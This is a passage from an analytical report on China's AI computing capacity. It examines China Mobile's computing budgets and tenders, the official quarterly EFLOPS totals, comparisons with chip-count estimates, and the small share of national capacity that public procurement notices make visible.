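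China Mobile's budget for computing is a closer measure, but it isn't consistent over time. The company planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan on computing in 2025 and 62.4% more in 2026, which would be about 61 billion. But its deputy general manager said that computing and network investment would be just over 37% of total investment in 2026, or about 51 billion. Either China Mobile spent less on computing in 2025 than it had planned, or it changed what the category includes. The AI supernodes it bought between April and October 2026 cost about 15 billion yuan before tax, so even if the budget is 51 billion, most of it must be for buildings, power, ordinary servers and later orders.

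China Mobile plans to spend 100 billion yuan on computing in 2027, a fifth of its 500 billion yuan total for investment and purchasing. Li (2026), in *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift*, reports that Chen expects AI capacity to double in each of the next two years.

China Mobile's budget is too small to meet its target at current prices. Doubling 112.7 EFLOPS would take about 230,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would cost 131 billion yuan at October's price of 570,000 yuan a card. If China Mobile spent its entire budget on servers, it could add about 86 EFLOPS. Huawei's next chip, which should be twice as fast, could make up the difference, and so could renting, since China Mobile counts rented machines in its total. The two autumn batches would supply about 36 EFLOPS, or a third of the first doubling. If China Mobile intends to meet the target, it will need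 to publish more large tenders in 2027, for servers or for rentals.

### National totals

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announces a figure for China's AI capacity every quarter, and the National Data Administration, which coordinates data policy, publishes its own.

| Date | EFLOPS | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry |
| End of September 2025 | About 1,054, from the later growth rate | Industry ministry |
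| End of December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry |
| End of June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | Industry ministry |

The ministry's figures come from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) and ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座* (2026). Xinhua gives the end-2025 total at FP16, and Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) uses the same format for the mid-2025 total of 788 EFLOPS.

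Part of the apparent doubling of capacity in the second half of 2025 comes from a change in who did the counting. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports the 2,400 EFLOPS as a rise of 50.9% since the end of 2025. That implies 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, so the institute and the data administration evidently use the same count, which is about 10% above the ministry's for the same day. Adjusting the 1,590 for that difference gives roughly 1,450 for December and reduces the increase in the last quarter of 2025 from more than 500 EFLOPS to about 400, in line with the quarters that followed.

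The market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur give lower figures than the ministry. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026) reports their forecast of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, a level that the ministry says China had already passed in September. Their growth rate implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025. IDC had earlier forecast only 1,037 EFLOPS for that year, so outside forecasters have also had to raise their figures sharply.

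It is unclear how much of the official total anyone has measured. At the end of 2025, the national monitoring system could observe 857 EFLOPS, or 54% of the total at that date, and schedule work on 96 EFLOPS, or 6% (Gao 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). Another platform, which connects computing centres, had gathered 362 EFLOPS by September 2026, or 14% of the national figure (United Daily News). Much of the remainder probably rests on reports from operators and local governments, which may use speeds that assume sparse calculations or count a rented machine twice.

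#### Comparing the totals with a count of chips

ChinaTalk offers an independent check because it counts chips by how China obtained them. Its estimate from early 2026 is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article estimates the total from the computing needs of Chinese AI models and also reaches about 2.8 million. Both estimates include servers abroad that Chinese companies use remotely, which must be subtracted before comparing the estimates with the official totals.

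| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| **In China** | **About 1.8 million** | |
| Used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The official total of 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, and the March 2026 total of 1,882 EFLOPS to about 1.9 million. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million falls between the two. This agreement is reassuring, but the smuggling estimate alone could be wrong by hundreds of thousands. ChinaTalk also counts chips sold, including any that have failed or not yet been installed.

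The growth since then is harder to reconcile with the supply of chips. The ministry's total rose by about 1,540 EFLOPS in the year to September 2026, equal to about 1.55 million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 is about 855,000 H100-equivalents. If smugglers also repeated their 2025 total of 312,000, and the other Chinese chipmakers sold as much in one year as ChinaTalk estimates they have sold so far, about 200,000, the supply would still be only 1.37 million. That figure includes Huawei's output from the last quarter of 2026, which falls outside the period.

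Huawei may have made more chips than Epoch AI thinks, and the other makers may have grown faster. But some of the official growth probably comes from old machines being reported for the first time, or from speeds being reported in a format that gives higher figures. The official totals are therefore more useful for roughly estimating total capacity than for estimating how many servers were installed in a particular quarter.

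Local totals can be compared with satellite images in the same way. Lian (2026) puts Hohhot's capacity at more than 125 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, 96% of it for AI. At that time, Huawei's Horinger campus, in the city's area, had one building running. It held about 19,000 H100-equivalents, or a sixth of Hohhot's AI total. The figures are compatible, since China Mobile and China Unicom also have AI centres in the city, but the images cover too little of Hohhot to confirm its total.

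### The share visible in public tenders

The share of national capacity that an outsider could find is the capacity covered by published notices divided by the national total. The next table gives estimates of the capacity covered by notices for mid-2026, in EFLOPS at FP16, and includes only machines that should have been running by then.

| Source | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| National tenders of 2023–2024 with known card counts | 41 | 41 |
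| China Telecom's I series of 2023 | 0 | 17 |
| China Mobile's inference tender of 2025 | 5 | 12 |
| China Mobile's supernodes of April 2026 | 0 | 5 |
| China Telecom's owned capacity added since mid-2025 | 0 | 28 |
| Local state-funded computing centres | 22 | 149 |
| **Total** | **68** | **252** |
| **Share of the national total** | **3%** | **12%** |

The low case divides by the higher official count, 2,400 EFLOPS, and the high case divides by the ministry's count, 2,185 EFLOPS. A central estimate is about 6%.

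Local centres cause most of the uncertainty. Reuters found 39.5 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres from 2023 to mid-2025. The low case assumes that half of it bought 910B servers at China Mobile's 2024 price. The high case assumes that spending continued at the same pace for another year and that all of it bought 910Cs. That could not have happened, because some of the money paid for buildings and the 910C wasn't on sale in 2023. The high case also assumes that every server China Telecom recently added came through a published notice.

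If the official count contains many duplicates and the true national total is nearer 1,800 EFLOPS, the high estimate of the tenders' share rises to 14%. The official count would have to be wrong by much more for tenders to be a good sample of the country's AI servers. Huawei's and VNET's two campuses alone come to about 9% of the ministry's total, if Epoch AI is right about their chips.

The tenders also seem to cover a shrinking share of national capacity. In mid-2025 the national tenders with known card counts equalled about 5% of the official 788 EFLOPS. A year later the same tenders, with the inference tender and the April supernodes added, equalled between 2% and 3% of the official total. Over the same year, China Mobile and China Telecom's combined share of the national total, including capacity they rent or reach through partners, fell from 18% to 11%. The carriers' capacity grew quickly,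 but other operators' capacity, or the official count, grew much faster.

The autumn tenders won't reverse this on their own. Their 114,600 cards would add about 55 EFLOPS, less than two weeks of China's growth at the pace the ministry reported for the third quarter of 2026.
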